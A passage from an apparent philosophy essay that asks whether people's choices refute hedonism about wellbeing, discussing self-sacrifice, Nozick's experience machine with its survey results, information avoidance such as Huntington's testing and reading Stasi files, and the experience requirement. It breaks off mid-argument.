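Anyone who uses choices as evidence of what is good for people must therefore exclude some choices. Otherwise, this man's choice would show that an early death was good for him. Hedonists avoid this difficulty because, as Overvold admits in a footnote, they can define self-sacrifice as knowingly choosing less pleasure for oneself than one could have had. Overvold rejects this solution because knowledge and achievement seem to have value of their own, and it is natural to think that people benefit from attaining them.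 A hedonist can accept that knowledge and achievement have value but deny that this makes them good for the person who attains them.

### Does the aim have to be about oneself?

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit finding out. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. An obvious response is to count only desires about one's own life.

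Overvold gives a more exact version of this filter. A desire counts towards your good only if what you want could not happen at a given time unless you existed at that time. The father's desire that his sons go to college doesn't count, because they can go after his death, but his desire to eat a good meal does, because he has to be alive to eat it.

Suppose a desire counts towards a person's own good only if it can't be satisfied unless that person exists. This test lets in some desires that don't seem to be for the person's own sake. *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) gives the example of wanting to help a friend learn to ride a bike. I can't help my friend unless I exist, so my desire passes the test, even if I help by buying them a bike I can barely afford. My desire not to commit tax fraud also passes, although people who commit tax fraud usually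 do it to benefit themselves.

The filter also excludes desires that seem relevant. *Three Papers in Ethics* (Appel 2021) describes a lawyer choosing between two unpaid cases. She cares deeply about one, but takes the other and leaves the first to a colleague who specialises in that area of law. If only desires about her own life count, she benefits from winning the case she hardly cares about, but not from her colleague winning the case she cares deeply about.

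The painter's aim in giving up income for posthumous fame would also fail the test, because people can admire paintings long after the painter has died. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can benefit from fame they never experience, but even if they are right, the painter could clearly have wanted the fame for themselves.

### Sympathy, commitment and one's own benefit

Another approach considers why people want things. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If the torture of other people makes you feel ill, your concern is sympathy. It is commitment if the torture doesn't make you worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Sen calls actions based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because other people's pleasure pleases you and their pain pains you. We might therefore count aims based on sympathy towards a person's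 own good and leave out those based on commitment.

The father who dies for his sons is a counterexample. He may well feel their disappointments as his own, but that doesn't mean he benefits from dying. In Heathwood's version, if he had lived, he would have felt guilty from time to time but would have got over it and had a long and satisfying life.

Sen's account of commitment also risks begging the question, because he describes commitment partly as choosing something you expect to leave you with less welfare than you could have had. If a hedonist takes "welfare" to mean happiness, every reversal becomes a commitment, even that of a student who picks a famous hospital out of vanity. Peacock argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for acting, not in how much welfare they expect. That avoids the problem, but we still have to decide which reasons are self-regarding.

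Thomas Schwartz, quoted by Heathwood, roughly defines a preference as self-regarding if it isn't based on an ultimate aim of promoting anyone else's welfare, goals or happiness. This is close to what premise 3 needs, but it isn't strict enough. Appel imagines an ageing conductor who loves his job but retires because the orchestra will sound better under someone younger. He does this for the sake of the music, which has no welfare, and not to benefit the audience or his successor. His preference is therefore self-regarding by Schwartz's definition, even though he gave up his job for something other than himself.

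We could instead count only preferences that people form solely with their own benefit in mind. This excludes the conductor's preference, but also many preferences for things people want for themselves. Someone who longs to climb a mountain is usually thinking about the mountain, and may never have considered whether climbing it would benefit them.

It also makes the result depend on what each person believes about wellbeing. Suppose we ask the worker choosing between the $80,000 job and the $140,000 job to consider only her own benefit. If she thinks that only happiness benefits her, she will pick the job with more sleep. If she thinks that prestige benefits her too, she may pick the one with more money. We can learn from her choice which theory she holds, but not whether that theory is true.

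I think the best option is to amend Schwartz's definition so that an aim is self-regarding if the person would still have it without any concern for other people, duty or a cause. Many aims will be mixed, but premise 3 requires only that some are purely self-regarding.

### Can a desire theorist do without a filter?

Heathwood argues that desire theorists can make sense of self-sacrifice while counting every desire. In his view, they should compare lives by how well each would satisfy the desires the person would have while living it, rather than by which life the person prefers at the moment of choosing. If the father lives, he will have decades of satisfied desires, and these can easily outweigh his disappointment about college. So the longer life can be better for him even though he prefers to die.

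Critics might reply that this works only when someone gives up their future. Suppose Alice badly wants to go dancing on Friday night but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. If she stays there all evening, she presumably wants to be there more than she wants to go dancing. It seems to follow that volunteering satisfies her desires better, so she has made no sacrifice.

Heathwood answers that this overlooks the desires she would have had at the disco, where she might have wanted to hear each song and dance with the person in front of her. If we stipulate that she would have spent the whole evening there wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is no longer obvious that volunteering was worse for her.

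Mariqueo-Russell accepts Heathwood's way of comparing lives but doubts that it covers every case. Someone who spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution may feel throughout that they would rather be in the park. They lose nothing later, so the loss must come while they are handing out the leaflets. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that desires don't always motivate us in proportion to their strength, so someone can act on a weaker desire to help. If that is right, a choice may not even show what someone most wants.

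Both proposals make it harder to infer from a choice which option is better for the chooser. Suppose the $140,000 job would satisfy desires with a total strength of 10 and frustrate desires with a total strength of 6, for a balance of 4. In the quieter job, the worker would soon care less about prestige, and the figures would be 8 and 2, for a balance of 6. On Heathwood's theory, the quieter job is better for her even if she now prefers the $140,000 job.

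This doesn't rescue hedonism, because the argument from choice requires only that what she chose was good for her in some respect. If every satisfied desire counts, her satisfied desire for prestige does too, whether or not she enjoys it. On this view, the father also gains something when his sons go to college, even though he loses far more. We then wouldn't need premise 3, because altruistic choices could also count against hedonism. But hedonists can point to Parfit's stranger as a reason not to count every desire.

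Appel separates a person's motives from what benefits them, and illustrates the distinction with made-up numbers. Alice would get 20 units of benefit from the pleasure of dancing with her friends and 15 from satisfying her wish to make them happy. Volunteering at a soup kitchen would give her 10 from the pleasure of helping and 40 from satisfying her wish to feed hungry people. Volunteering is better for her overall, by 50 to 35. But Appel still calls it self-sacrifice, because it gives her only 10 units of what she wanted for her own sake, compared with 20 from dancing.

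A hedonist would agree that Alice gave something up for others, but would count only the pleasure towards her own good. On that view the disco was better for her, because it scored 20 for pleasure and the alternative scored 10.

Appel's approach has the odd result that people can sacrifice themselves by doing what is best for them. Mariqueo-Russell objects to a similar claim with the case of someone who donates a kidney to a stranger, who turns out to be a billionaire and gives the donor a fortune in thanks. The donor meant to make a sacrifice, but it seems wrong to say that they made one. We don't have to settle how to use the word "sacrifice" for premise 3. We need to know what people were aiming at, and Appel is right that this is a separate question from who benefited.

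### When a sacrifice pays off

Success in helping others sometimes seems to be good for the helper, perhaps because of how much they gave up for it. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, compares two athletes who train equally hard for an Olympic medal. Fred loves training and is happy to be away from home. Greg dislikes it and misses his wife and children. Greg seems to have more to gain from winning, because if he loses, he will have made his sacrifices for nothing. Portmore concludes that having one's sacrifices turn out to be worthwhile is good for a person in itself.

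This can be true even if the sacrifice was for someone else. In another of Portmore's examples, Dr Smith neglects her family and gives up professional recognition to look for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She finds one but has a heart attack on her way to publish it, and a stranger who objects to her use of fetal stem cells destroys the only records. She dies a few days later. Her goal was to cure patients, but Portmore thinks the loss of the records is a terrible misfortune for her as well as for them.

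Suppose Hal and Ian each spend ten miserable years in a marriage, divorce, and then have ten happy years with someone else. Hal's second marriage succeeds because of what he learned from his first, while Ian learned nothing from his. Portmore thinks Hal's life went better. If he is right, hedonism is false, because a hedonist has to say that the two lives were equally good for them if their experiences were equally pleasant throughout. A hedonist could try to explain our preference for Hal's life by saying that it makes a better story, or that we imagine him looking back on his first marriage with less regret.

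But this kind of benefit can't explain why anyone would give up happiness. Portmore holds that success can at most make up for a sacrifice. If you sacrifice 10 units of wellbeing and the sacrifice turns out to be worthwhile, that can give you back no more than 10, so you have no reason to make sacrifices just to get this benefit.

The wish not to have wasted past effort might explain why people persist with something that makes them less happy. Someone halfway through a PhD may finish it because they don't want to have wasted three years. Economists call this the sunk-cost fallacy, since nothing can bring the years back. Portmore replies that later events can change whether those years had a point, and so how much they detract from the person's life as a whole. The medical students who gave up happiness for prestigious hospitals had already put years of work into their careers, so some of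 them may have reasoned this way. A hedonist who calls this reasoning an error needs some reason besides the happiness the students gave up.

### Sorting the aims in the surveys

The table shows how two of the tests apply to aims that seemed to compete with happiness in the surveys. The first test is whether the person has to exist for the aim to succeed, as in Overvold's filter. The second is whether the person is likely to have the aim for other people's sake.

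| Aim | Must the person exist? | For other people's sake? | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family happiness | No | Usually | Plainly for others |
| Sense of purpose | Yes | Depends on the purpose | Mixed |
| Legacy | No | If the point is to be useful, but not if it is fame | Mixed |
| Status | Yes, except after death | Rarely | Plainly for oneself |
| Career success | Yes | Sometimes, to support a family or serve the public | Mixed |
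| Control over one's life | Yes | Rarely | Plainly for oneself |
| Health | Yes | Occasionally, as when a parent wants to live to see a child grow up | Mostly for oneself |

These judgements are about typical cases, since the surveys mostly didn't ask people why they wanted these things. Some people want their family to be happy mainly because they have to live with them. Others seek status because their parents expect it.

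Family happiness is the easiest of these aims for a hedonist to explain. Purpose is harder to classify because it has no content of its own. A nurse may find purpose in her patients and a chess player in chess. Purpose influenced the Cornell students' choices, but we don't know how much of that influence came from a wish to help others.

Choosing health usually satisfies premise 3, but it doesn't give us a non-hedonic good if health is only a means to happiness.

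The best support for premise 3 therefore comes from status and control. Both had only small weights among the Cornell students, but the medical students were apparently willing to give up some happiness for prestige. This is slightly awkward for critics of hedonism, because the strongest evidence that people want something for themselves involves prestige, which few philosophers would count as good for us in itself.

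### When can a hedonist call a preference moral?

Hedonists might classify even these preferences as moral. The medical student may have thought she had a duty to make the most of her talents, and the painter may have felt they owed it to art to work in a particular style. But if the only reason to call a choice moral is that the person wasn't pursuing happiness, no choice could ever satisfy premise 3, and the classification would be as empty as calling every choice of less happiness an error.

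"Moral" usually has a narrower meaning than this. According to *Altruism Versus Self-Interest*, moral philosophers of the last two centuries have typically identified moral concern with some form of altruism. Finlay (2007), in *Too Much Morality*, also analyses morality as essentially concerned with others. In this sense, wanting prestige for yourself isn't a moral aim. Some philosophers believe in duties to oneself, and they distinguish acting on such a duty from acting out of self-interest. A hedonist could use this distinction, but would need evidence that the student believed she had such a duty and acted on it.

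People's moral beliefs aren't a perfect guide either. Appel cites Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim while believing it is wrong. Huck acts for Jim's sake, even though he wouldn't call his motive moral. For the hedonist's purposes, it is enough that he isn't acting for his own sake.

Guilt is one kind of evidence. If the worker would feel guilty about taking the quieter job, she may think she owes it to someone to earn more. If she would only feel envious of friends with better jobs, she probably wants the money or prestige for herself. But guilt can also mean there was no sacrifice. Heathwood imagines someone who would feel so guilty about not giving to charity that giving leaves them better off. If they foresee this, they aren't making a reversal.

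We can also ask whether anyone owes the person gratitude. A daughter should be grateful to a father who gives up sleep for years to pay for her education. Nobody owes a medical student thanks for going to a hospital because it is famous. This test can miss duties that benefit nobody in particular, such as a duty to keep a promise to someone who has died. It may also mislead us when people do good by accident, since we can be glad of what they did without owing them thanks.

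Choices that affect nobody else would be better evidence. Suppose a grandparent pays the daughter's fees, and the father still wants the $140,000 job, although he has nobody else to spend the money on and would do equally useful work in the quieter job. He might still be acting out of duty, so we would also need to ask whether he thinks turning the job down would be wrong.

For mixed aims such as legacy, we could ask whether it matters to the person that they are the one who succeeds. Appel separates caring about honesty from caring about one's own honesty by asking whether you would rather tell a lie yourself or tell the truth while five other people lie. Similarly, we could ask the painter to imagine that another artist's equally good paintings will survive instead. If the painter thinks that would be just as good, they care about art. If they want the surviving work to be their own, the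 reason may still be that they believe they have a special duty to use their talent. But a painter who feels no such duty, and simply wants people to remember them, has chosen less happiness for their own sake.

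## Do people prefer painful truths to comforting illusions?

A hedonist can always suspect that a painter who wants posthumous fame feels some duty to art. Choosing a real life over a more pleasant illusion seems to be better evidence against hedonism, because someone could want a real life for themselves even if it affected no one else. Philosophers have used this example against hedonism more than any other.

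### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain to give you any experience you desired. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, not knowing you were there, while thinking and feeling that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You would choose your experiences two years at a time, perhaps from a large library of other people's lives, and come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years.

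You are meant to assume the machine won't fail, because it gives you whatever experiences you have chosen. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and look after them. You are also meant to ignore who will service the machines and any brief distress about plugging in. In a 1989 version, the choice is for life, and friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines.

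These conditions are meant to ensure that the first three premises of the argument from choice are true. Someone who refuses to plug in gives up happiness, knows what they are giving up, and doesn't do it for anyone else's sake. The hedonist would then have to deny premise 4, the claim that what a person chooses in this way is good for them.

Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into the experience machine for three reasons. We want to write the novel, not just feel as if we had written it. We care what kind of people we are, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make. He then imagined a "transformation machine" that would give us any character we liked, and a "result machine" that would produce any result in the world that we would have produced. If we still wouldn't be content with machines,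 perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves.

### Would people plug in?

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Weijers gave 79 students Nozick's 1974 description of the machine, and only 16% said they would plug in. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a much shorter description, and 29% said they would.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that, by mistake, they had been in an experience machine all along. They could unplug, or go back to the life they knew and forget what they had learned. One group learned nothing about their real lives. Another learned that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

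The table shows how many people in each study chose the machine.

| Study | Choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | enter a machine for almost constant pleasure | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | enter a machine to escape an almost entirely unpleasant future | 26% |
| de Brigard | stay in the machine, knowing nothing about real life | 46% |
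| de Brigard | stay in the machine, when real life is in prison | 87% |
| de Brigard | stay in the machine, when real life is in Monaco | 50% |

Stevenson (2018) says in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that hedonists have used results like these to argue that there is no widespread intuition against their view.

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational tendency to prefer things as they are. It has several possible causes. People mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining something of equal value. They also stick with things they have already paid for, like a tennis club member who keeps playing despite a painful elbow. Someone who refuses Nozick's machine may be reluctant to leave the life they have, whether or not it is real.

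Hindriks and Douven's second result supports this. Only 26% of their participants would enter a machine to escape a miserable future, whereas 87% of de Brigard's students would stay in one to avoid prison. The machine spares people misery in both cases, but de Brigard's students were asked to imagine they were already inside it. The descriptions differed in other ways too, and de Brigard's groups were small, but the starting point probably made some difference.

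Attachment to the life people already have can't explain everything, though. Of the students who knew nothing about their real lives, 54% would leave the only life they remembered for one that might be worse. Some may have been curious or hoped for something better.

Preferring a familiar life also may not be a mistake. Someone might stay in the machine because they are attached to their work and to the people they think of as friends. That person isn't choosing reality, but they may not be choosing pleasure either. The hedonist's argument requires the preference to be an error that people would want to correct if they noticed it, which none of these experiments tested.

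### What is best for Boris?

To reduce status quo bias, Weijers asked 82 students about a stranger named Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to ignore the effects on other people and say what was best for Boris. A narrow majority, 54.5%, chose the machine.

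This result is much more favourable to hedonism than the finding that 16% would enter Nozick's machine. But over 45% still thought a much less enjoyable life in reality was better for Boris. The argument from choice doesn't need a majority, and these students weren't defending their own way of life.

The majority needn't be hedonists either. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone can value both pleasure and reality but think a great deal of pleasure matters more. To test whether people hold this view, Rowland gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in reality. Seventy-three chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

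Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist should give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls this a mistake that severely undermines the study. I think that is too harsh, because Rowland also asked people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself.

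Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, raise a more interesting objection, which they call the "freebie problem". When two lives are equally happy, choosing the real one sacrifices no happiness, so it makes sense to choose it even if you doubt that reality has any value. Suppose you are 95% sure that hedonism is true, but think that reality would be worth 10 units of wellbeing if hedonism were false. Choosing reality for Boris then gives him an expected gain of 0.5 units with no loss of happiness. If the machine offered him one extra unit of pleasure, you would choose the machine.

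Rowland's study doesn't show how much people care about reality, and some of the 73 may have cared very little. But in Weijers's version, Boris has to give up a lot of enjoyment to live in reality. Together, the two studies suggest that most people give reality some weight, and that about half think it is worth a large loss of pleasure.

### Did people believe in the machine?

Someone who refuses because they expect the machine to break down doesn't believe they are giving up happiness. In Weijers's test of the original machine, 34% of those who refused seemed to reject one of the conditions, for example by doubting that the machine would work. Another 10% seemed to add something to the story, such as the machine being "scary or unnatural". The encyclopedia entry replies that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's reasons for refusing, so it is unfair to count that reason as a misunderstanding.

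Even if we exclude both groups and assume they don't overlap, about 47% of the whole sample refused without an obvious misunderstanding, about three times the 16% who accepted. Status quo bias may have influenced some of the 47%, but people don't mention it when they explain their answers.

Some people who refuse to enter the experience machine themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently, which looks like a sign of bias. Defenders of Nozick's argument have replied that trained philosophers are immune to such biases. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested this claim and found that philosophers' answers to different versions were only slightly more consistent than other people's. Philosophers also don't seem to be much better at following the instructions, since 46% of those who chose reality imagined the case incorrectly in some way,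 compared with 39% of laypeople. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although the instructions were to ignore them.

Some philosophers have argued that Nozick's thought experiment is flawed. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, discusses Ben Bramble's worry that the person in the tank might not be you, because the machine has to erase your memory of plugging in. Christopher Belshaw adds that if you suddenly found yourself writing as well as Proust, you would get suspicious, so the machine would have to change your mind quite drastically. If plugging in would end your existence, a hedonist has a good reason to refuse. Buscicchi replies that Nozick clearly meant you to survive. He probably did, but people who feel that they would not survive may still refuse for this reason.

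Matthew Silverstein argues that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire not to plug into the experience machine. Buscicchi finds this too strong, but thinks people may refuse partly because the idea of plugging in is unpleasant. Nozick tells us to ignore this distress, but people may be unable to, just as they put off going to the dentist even when they know they would be better off going. Distress could explain a hasty refusal, but it is a less convincing explanation when someone thinks about the machine calmly and still doesn't want it. There is no direct evidence of how much distress affects people's answers.

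Hindriks and Douven tried to make the choice less strange by replacing the machine with a daily pill that would make people's experiences almost exclusively pleasurable without harming their health. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. A pill is more familiar, which may reduce people's fears, but it also leaves them in the real world with their real friends. People who refuse the machine because they want contact with reality should therefore mind the pill less. The 47% who refused the pill may have wanted their feelings to fit what was happening, and to feel sad at a funeral, for example. In another version, the pill improved people's overall functioning rather than giving them pleasure, and 89% accepted it.

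Answers also seem to depend on who is asked. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, looked at individual differences such as personality, wellbeing and familiarity with technology. Buscicchi reports the preliminary findings that unhappy people were more willing to plug in, and that people very interested in virtual reality were slightly less opposed to plugging in. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. However, these users know they are in a virtual world and mostly talk to real people, so their pleasure doesn't depend on the kind of deception Nozick described.

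In 2021, Kelly Inglis proposed a different machine, which would give everyone in the world constant pure pleasure without any simulated life. Only 5.3% of respondents thought this would be a good future, but a question about the future of the world raises moral concerns that Nozick tried to exclude.

### Choosing not to know

The choice to enter an experience machine is hypothetical, but people often have to decide whether to learn an unwelcome fact, and many would prefer not to know it.

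Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein reviewed the research on information avoidance in 2017. On their account, someone actively avoids information only if they know it is available and would turn it down even if it were free. Psychologists also call this deliberate ignorance. If you have never looked up the annual rainfall in Lima, you probably just aren't interested, and you wouldn't mind being told. A woman who leaves a letter from the clinic unopened for a month is avoiding its contents because she cares about them.

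In 2017 Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero published surveys that asked more than 2,000 adults in Germany and Spain whether they would want to know ten things, including when they or their partner would die and whether their marriage would end in divorce. Between 85% and 90% didn't want to know about the bad events, and between 40% and 70% didn't want to know about the good ones. Only 1% consistently wanted to know.

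Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero think some people prefer ignorance because they expect to regret finding out. As this theory predicts, those who preferred ignorance were more risk-averse and more likely to buy life and legal insurance.

This may not all be a preference for comfort over truth. Someone who doesn't want to hear the result of a football match before watching it still wants to know the result later. It is also hard to imagine knowing the date of your partner's death without imagining that the knowledge would spoil your remaining time together. Nobody can really find out these dates, so the answers are as hypothetical as the ones about the machine.

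People at risk of Huntington's disease have a real choice about whether to learn a possibly painful truth. Huntington's is an inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age and has no cure. A person with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a direct genetic test, available since 1993, can show whether they did. In the UK, the Huntington's Disease Prediction Consortium estimated that only about 17% of people at 50% risk took the test between 1994 and 2014. Before any test existed, most people at risk had said in surveys that they would want one.

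The low uptake may be partly because some people didn't know about the test or were worried about insurance, and a positive result is also bad news for the person's children. But Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey reported in 2013 that untested people tended to be optimistic about their health and to make decisions, including about retirement, as if they didn't have the disease. Many of them seem to have settled on the more comfortable belief instead of staying undecided.

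More recent research suggests that avoidance is common but far from universal. In 2025, Konstantin Offer and colleagues combined 92 studies and found that nearly one in three people avoided medical information. The rates were about 40% for Alzheimer's and Huntington's and 24% for diabetes, which doctors can treat.

People sometimes avoid information for reasons other than fear. In 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results of experiments in which people could choose whether to learn how their decisions would affect someone else. About 40% chose not to find out, and people behaved less generously when they had this option than when the experimenters told them. Ignorance may have given them an excuse to be selfish while thinking well of themselves.

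### Beliefs that feel good or bad

In the simplest economic models, free information can never make you worse off. You check the forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella, and if it doesn't help, you can ignore it. Avoiding information makes no sense in these models unless it would affect how other people treat you.

Economists have therefore built models of belief-based utility, in which people enjoy or suffer from their beliefs directly. In 2001 Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed one that includes feelings about the future, such as anxiety. To see how such a model applies to Huntington's, let p be the probability that you will get the disease, and v(p) how good or bad it is to live with that belief. Let B be the practical benefit of knowing, such as being able to plan your career. You should take the test if

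B > v(p) − [p × v(1) + (1 − p) × v(0)]

The term in square brackets is your expected mood once you know the result. Suppose your mood would be 8 out of 10 if you knew you were healthy, 3 if you knew you would become ill, and 7 if you remained unsure. If p is one half, your expected mood after the test is 5.5, which is 1.5 lower than if you don't take it. So the test is worth taking only if its practical benefit is greater than 1.5.

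Someone else might find the uncertainty unbearable and have a mood of 4 until they know. For them, the test raises their expected mood by 1.5, even if they can do nothing with the result. The model can therefore explain why some people seek the same bad news that others avoid. In the UK figures, the most common reason for taking the test, given by about 70% of people, was to reduce uncertainty.

Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker went further in 2005 and modelled people as holding whichever beliefs best balance pleasant expectations against good decisions. Being slightly too optimistic makes the future more enjoyable to think about and usually makes decisions only slightly worse, so it is worth having. Oster and colleagues argue that this model fits their findings on Huntington's. An untested person can enjoy expecting a long life, at the risk of saving for a retirement they won't live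 to see.

In these models, v doesn't have to measure pleasure, though they may sound hedonistic, because economists infer it from what people choose. A woman who takes the test because she despises self-deception could have a high v(1) even if the news makes her miserable. So a belief-based model can predict people's choices well whether or not they care only about how they feel.

### Does avoidance support hedonism?

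Many people who decline to know when they will die would presumably also refuse the experience machine, and these choices are consistent. Someone who declines to learn the date lacks a piece of knowledge but may have no false beliefs, while someone in the machine is wrong about nearly everything. People might also value truth but give up a little of it to avoid years of dread, just as someone who values friendship might miss a party to get some sleep.

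Information avoidance is therefore weak support for hedonism. It shows that people care about how they feel, which almost every theory of wellbeing allows. Hedonists need the stronger claim that nothing else is good for people in itself, and information avoidance can't establish that, however common it is. If even one person knowingly chooses a painful and useless truth for their own sake, that choice satisfies the first three premises of the argument from choice.

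Avoidance does, however, give a reason to distrust what people say about the machine. Most people at risk of Huntington's said they would want to know, but most didn't take the test when they could. If people overstate how much they want the truth when the choice is imaginary, some of those who refuse the machine might accept it if it were real. But people may think less clearly when frightened, so the real choice isn't always the better guide to what they value.

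Status quo bias could also explain both sets of results, since refusing the machine and not booking a test both leave things as they are. An experiment by Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff, published in 2017, helps separate avoiding information from status quo bias. Students had to give up $10 to avoid having their blood tested for herpes. About 5% did so for the type that usually causes cold sores, and about 16% for the type that usually causes genital herpes. So some people will pay not to know, but most of these students accepted the test when it was the default.

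People who avoid the truth may also be wrong about how it will make them feel. A Canadian study published in 1992 followed people who had taken an earlier, less certain test for Huntington's. A year later, those who had received bad news were no more distressed on average than before the test. They had chosen to be tested, so they may have been unusually good at coping. But if others would cope just as well, some people who avoid the test are giving up its practical benefits for nothing, and a hedonist should think they are making a mistake.

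### Do people want the truth only because it is useful?

A hedonist still has to explain why anyone would choose reality over a more pleasant illusion. The obvious explanation is that true beliefs are useful. If you are happy only because you don't know that your spouse is having an affair, you could find out tomorrow. As *Hedonism* points out, pleasure based on knowledge is likely to last longer than pleasure based on ignorance.

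This explains a lot of ordinary truth-seeking, but not the refusal of a machine that can't fail. The same chapter imagines someone who will die long before the machine could break down. Their pleasure is perfectly secure, yet their life may still seem to lack something. (Some hedonists accept this and say that pleasures count for more when they are based on truth.)

Perhaps people want the truth because they enjoy learning it. Buscicchi cites psychological research on two kinds of curiosity, the desire to relieve the discomfort of not knowing and the desire for the enjoyment of discovery. Both could lead a hedonist to read a painful letter, but they aren't good reasons to refuse the machine, because inside it you wouldn't know there was anything to find out, and it could give you all the pleasures of discovery. In the 1989 version, Nozick similarly points out that the machine could supply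 the pleasant feeling of being connected to reality.

A better explanation is that people learn to care about truth because it is usually useful, and go on caring when it isn't. A child who is hurt by believing comforting falsehoods grows into an adult who dislikes even harmless deception. This is probably partly right, but explaining how people came to want truth for its own sake doesn't show that they really want something else. The hedonist would still have to argue that this desire is a poor guide to what is good for them.

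The choice to read one's Stasi file is a real case that comes closer to Nozick's question than most medical tests do. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept files on millions of people, often with the help of informers among their friends and colleagues. Since 1992 people have been able to read their own files, and they have made more than three million applications. Most of what they learn now has little practical use, and it can be very painful.

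We can't assume that everyone who applied to read their file wanted the truth for its own sake. Some needed evidence for compensation claims, some hoped to find nothing, and others couldn't bear to go on wondering which of their friends had informed on them. The clearest evidence against hedonism would come from someone who had stopped wondering, expected to be unhappier after reading the file, and applied anyway because they wanted to know what had happened in their own life.

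Other people decided not to apply. Ralph Hertwig and Dagmar Ellerbrock found that some of them thought the files no longer mattered, while others were afraid of learning that someone close to them had been an informer. A man who leaves his file unread so that he can go on trusting an old friend may be protecting his own peace of mind. He may also value the friendship itself more than knowing what his friend did forty years ago.

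## Can something a person never experiences be bad for them?

Suppose a man in the former East Germany dies without opening his Stasi file, never learning that an old friend informed on him. The reports had no consequences for him, and he enjoyed the friendship to the end. If hedonism is true, the betrayal did not harm him, which many people find hard to accept.

Hedonists can accept that something a person never notices can harm them. Suppose the reports had cost the man a professorship he would have loved, and he never learned that anyone had considered him for it. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, measures harm by comparing someone's whole life with the life they would otherwise have had. By that measure the reports harmed him, because his life contained less pleasure than it would have without them. *Posthumous Harm* points out that hedonists can count death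 as bad in the same way, since it can deprive someone of a better life. But hedonists must deny that something can harm a person if it makes no difference to how their life feels.

### Three versions of the experience requirement

Some opponents of hedonism also deny that something a person never experiences can be bad for them, because they accept the experience requirement. This is the claim that nothing can make us better or worse off unless it affects our experience. If they are right, two lives that feel exactly the same are equally good for the people living them. Philosophers have also used the term "experience requirement" for other claims.

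In *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, Hawkins (2016) uses "experientialism" for the view that only experiences are good or bad for people in themselves. Hedonists are experientialists, but so is someone who thinks that Freud's clear thinking was a valuable state of mind even though it was painful. That person rejects hedonism and can still accept the experience requirement.

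A weaker claim is that things outside the mind can benefit us, but only if we know about them or enjoy them. In *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, Alwood (2023) defends a version on which nothing is good for you unless you have good feelings about it. An objective-list theorist can accept this by listing friendship and virtue as goods and adding that pleasure is part of each. Simple desire theorists can't, because they think getting what you want is good for you even if you never learn that you got it.

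Bramble shows that this weaker claim doesn't guarantee the experience requirement. Suppose fame is good for people who enjoy it, and a novelist loses her fame without finding out. She feels the same as before, but she has lost something that was benefiting her. Alwood also wants the quality of someone's experience to improve whenever their wellbeing does, and a list of enjoyed goods doesn't ensure that either.

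Sumner's later theory, from 1996, satisfies one version of the experience requirement but not another. Sumner identifies wellbeing with authentic happiness. To be well off, you must feel good and judge your life to be good, and your happiness must not rest on false information or on values that aren't your own. Sumner regards this as keeping an experience requirement, because nobody can be well off without being happy. On this theory, you can't be better off than you think, but you can be worse off. As Hawkins notes, a partner's secret affair can make you worse off without changing how you feel.

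James Griffin, who coined the phrase "experience requirement", rejected the requirement. He argued that someone who wants to accomplish something with their life wants more than a sense of accomplishment.

### The deceived businessman

In an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, a businessman dies happy, believing that his family loved him, that his colleagues respected him and that he had achieved a great deal. In fact they despised him, and his achievements were an illusion.

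In a 1970 essay on death, Thomas Nagel discussed a similar case, in which a man's friends betray him and mock him behind his back, but he never suffers for it. Nagel rejected the idea that what the man doesn't know can't hurt him. He thought that having disloyal friends is already bad for us, and that this is why discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy.

Someone who discovers a betrayal does seem to be upset about the betrayal itself, which shows that he cared about loyalty. But people also get upset about things that weren't bad for them, such as the torture of a stranger. A hedonist can therefore still deny that the betrayal was making him worse off before he found out.

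A more direct argument compares the businessman with another man whose life felt exactly the same, but whose family and colleagues really did love and respect him. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out Eden Lin's version of the argument, in which one of the two people is in an experience machine. Applied to the businessmen, it goes like this:

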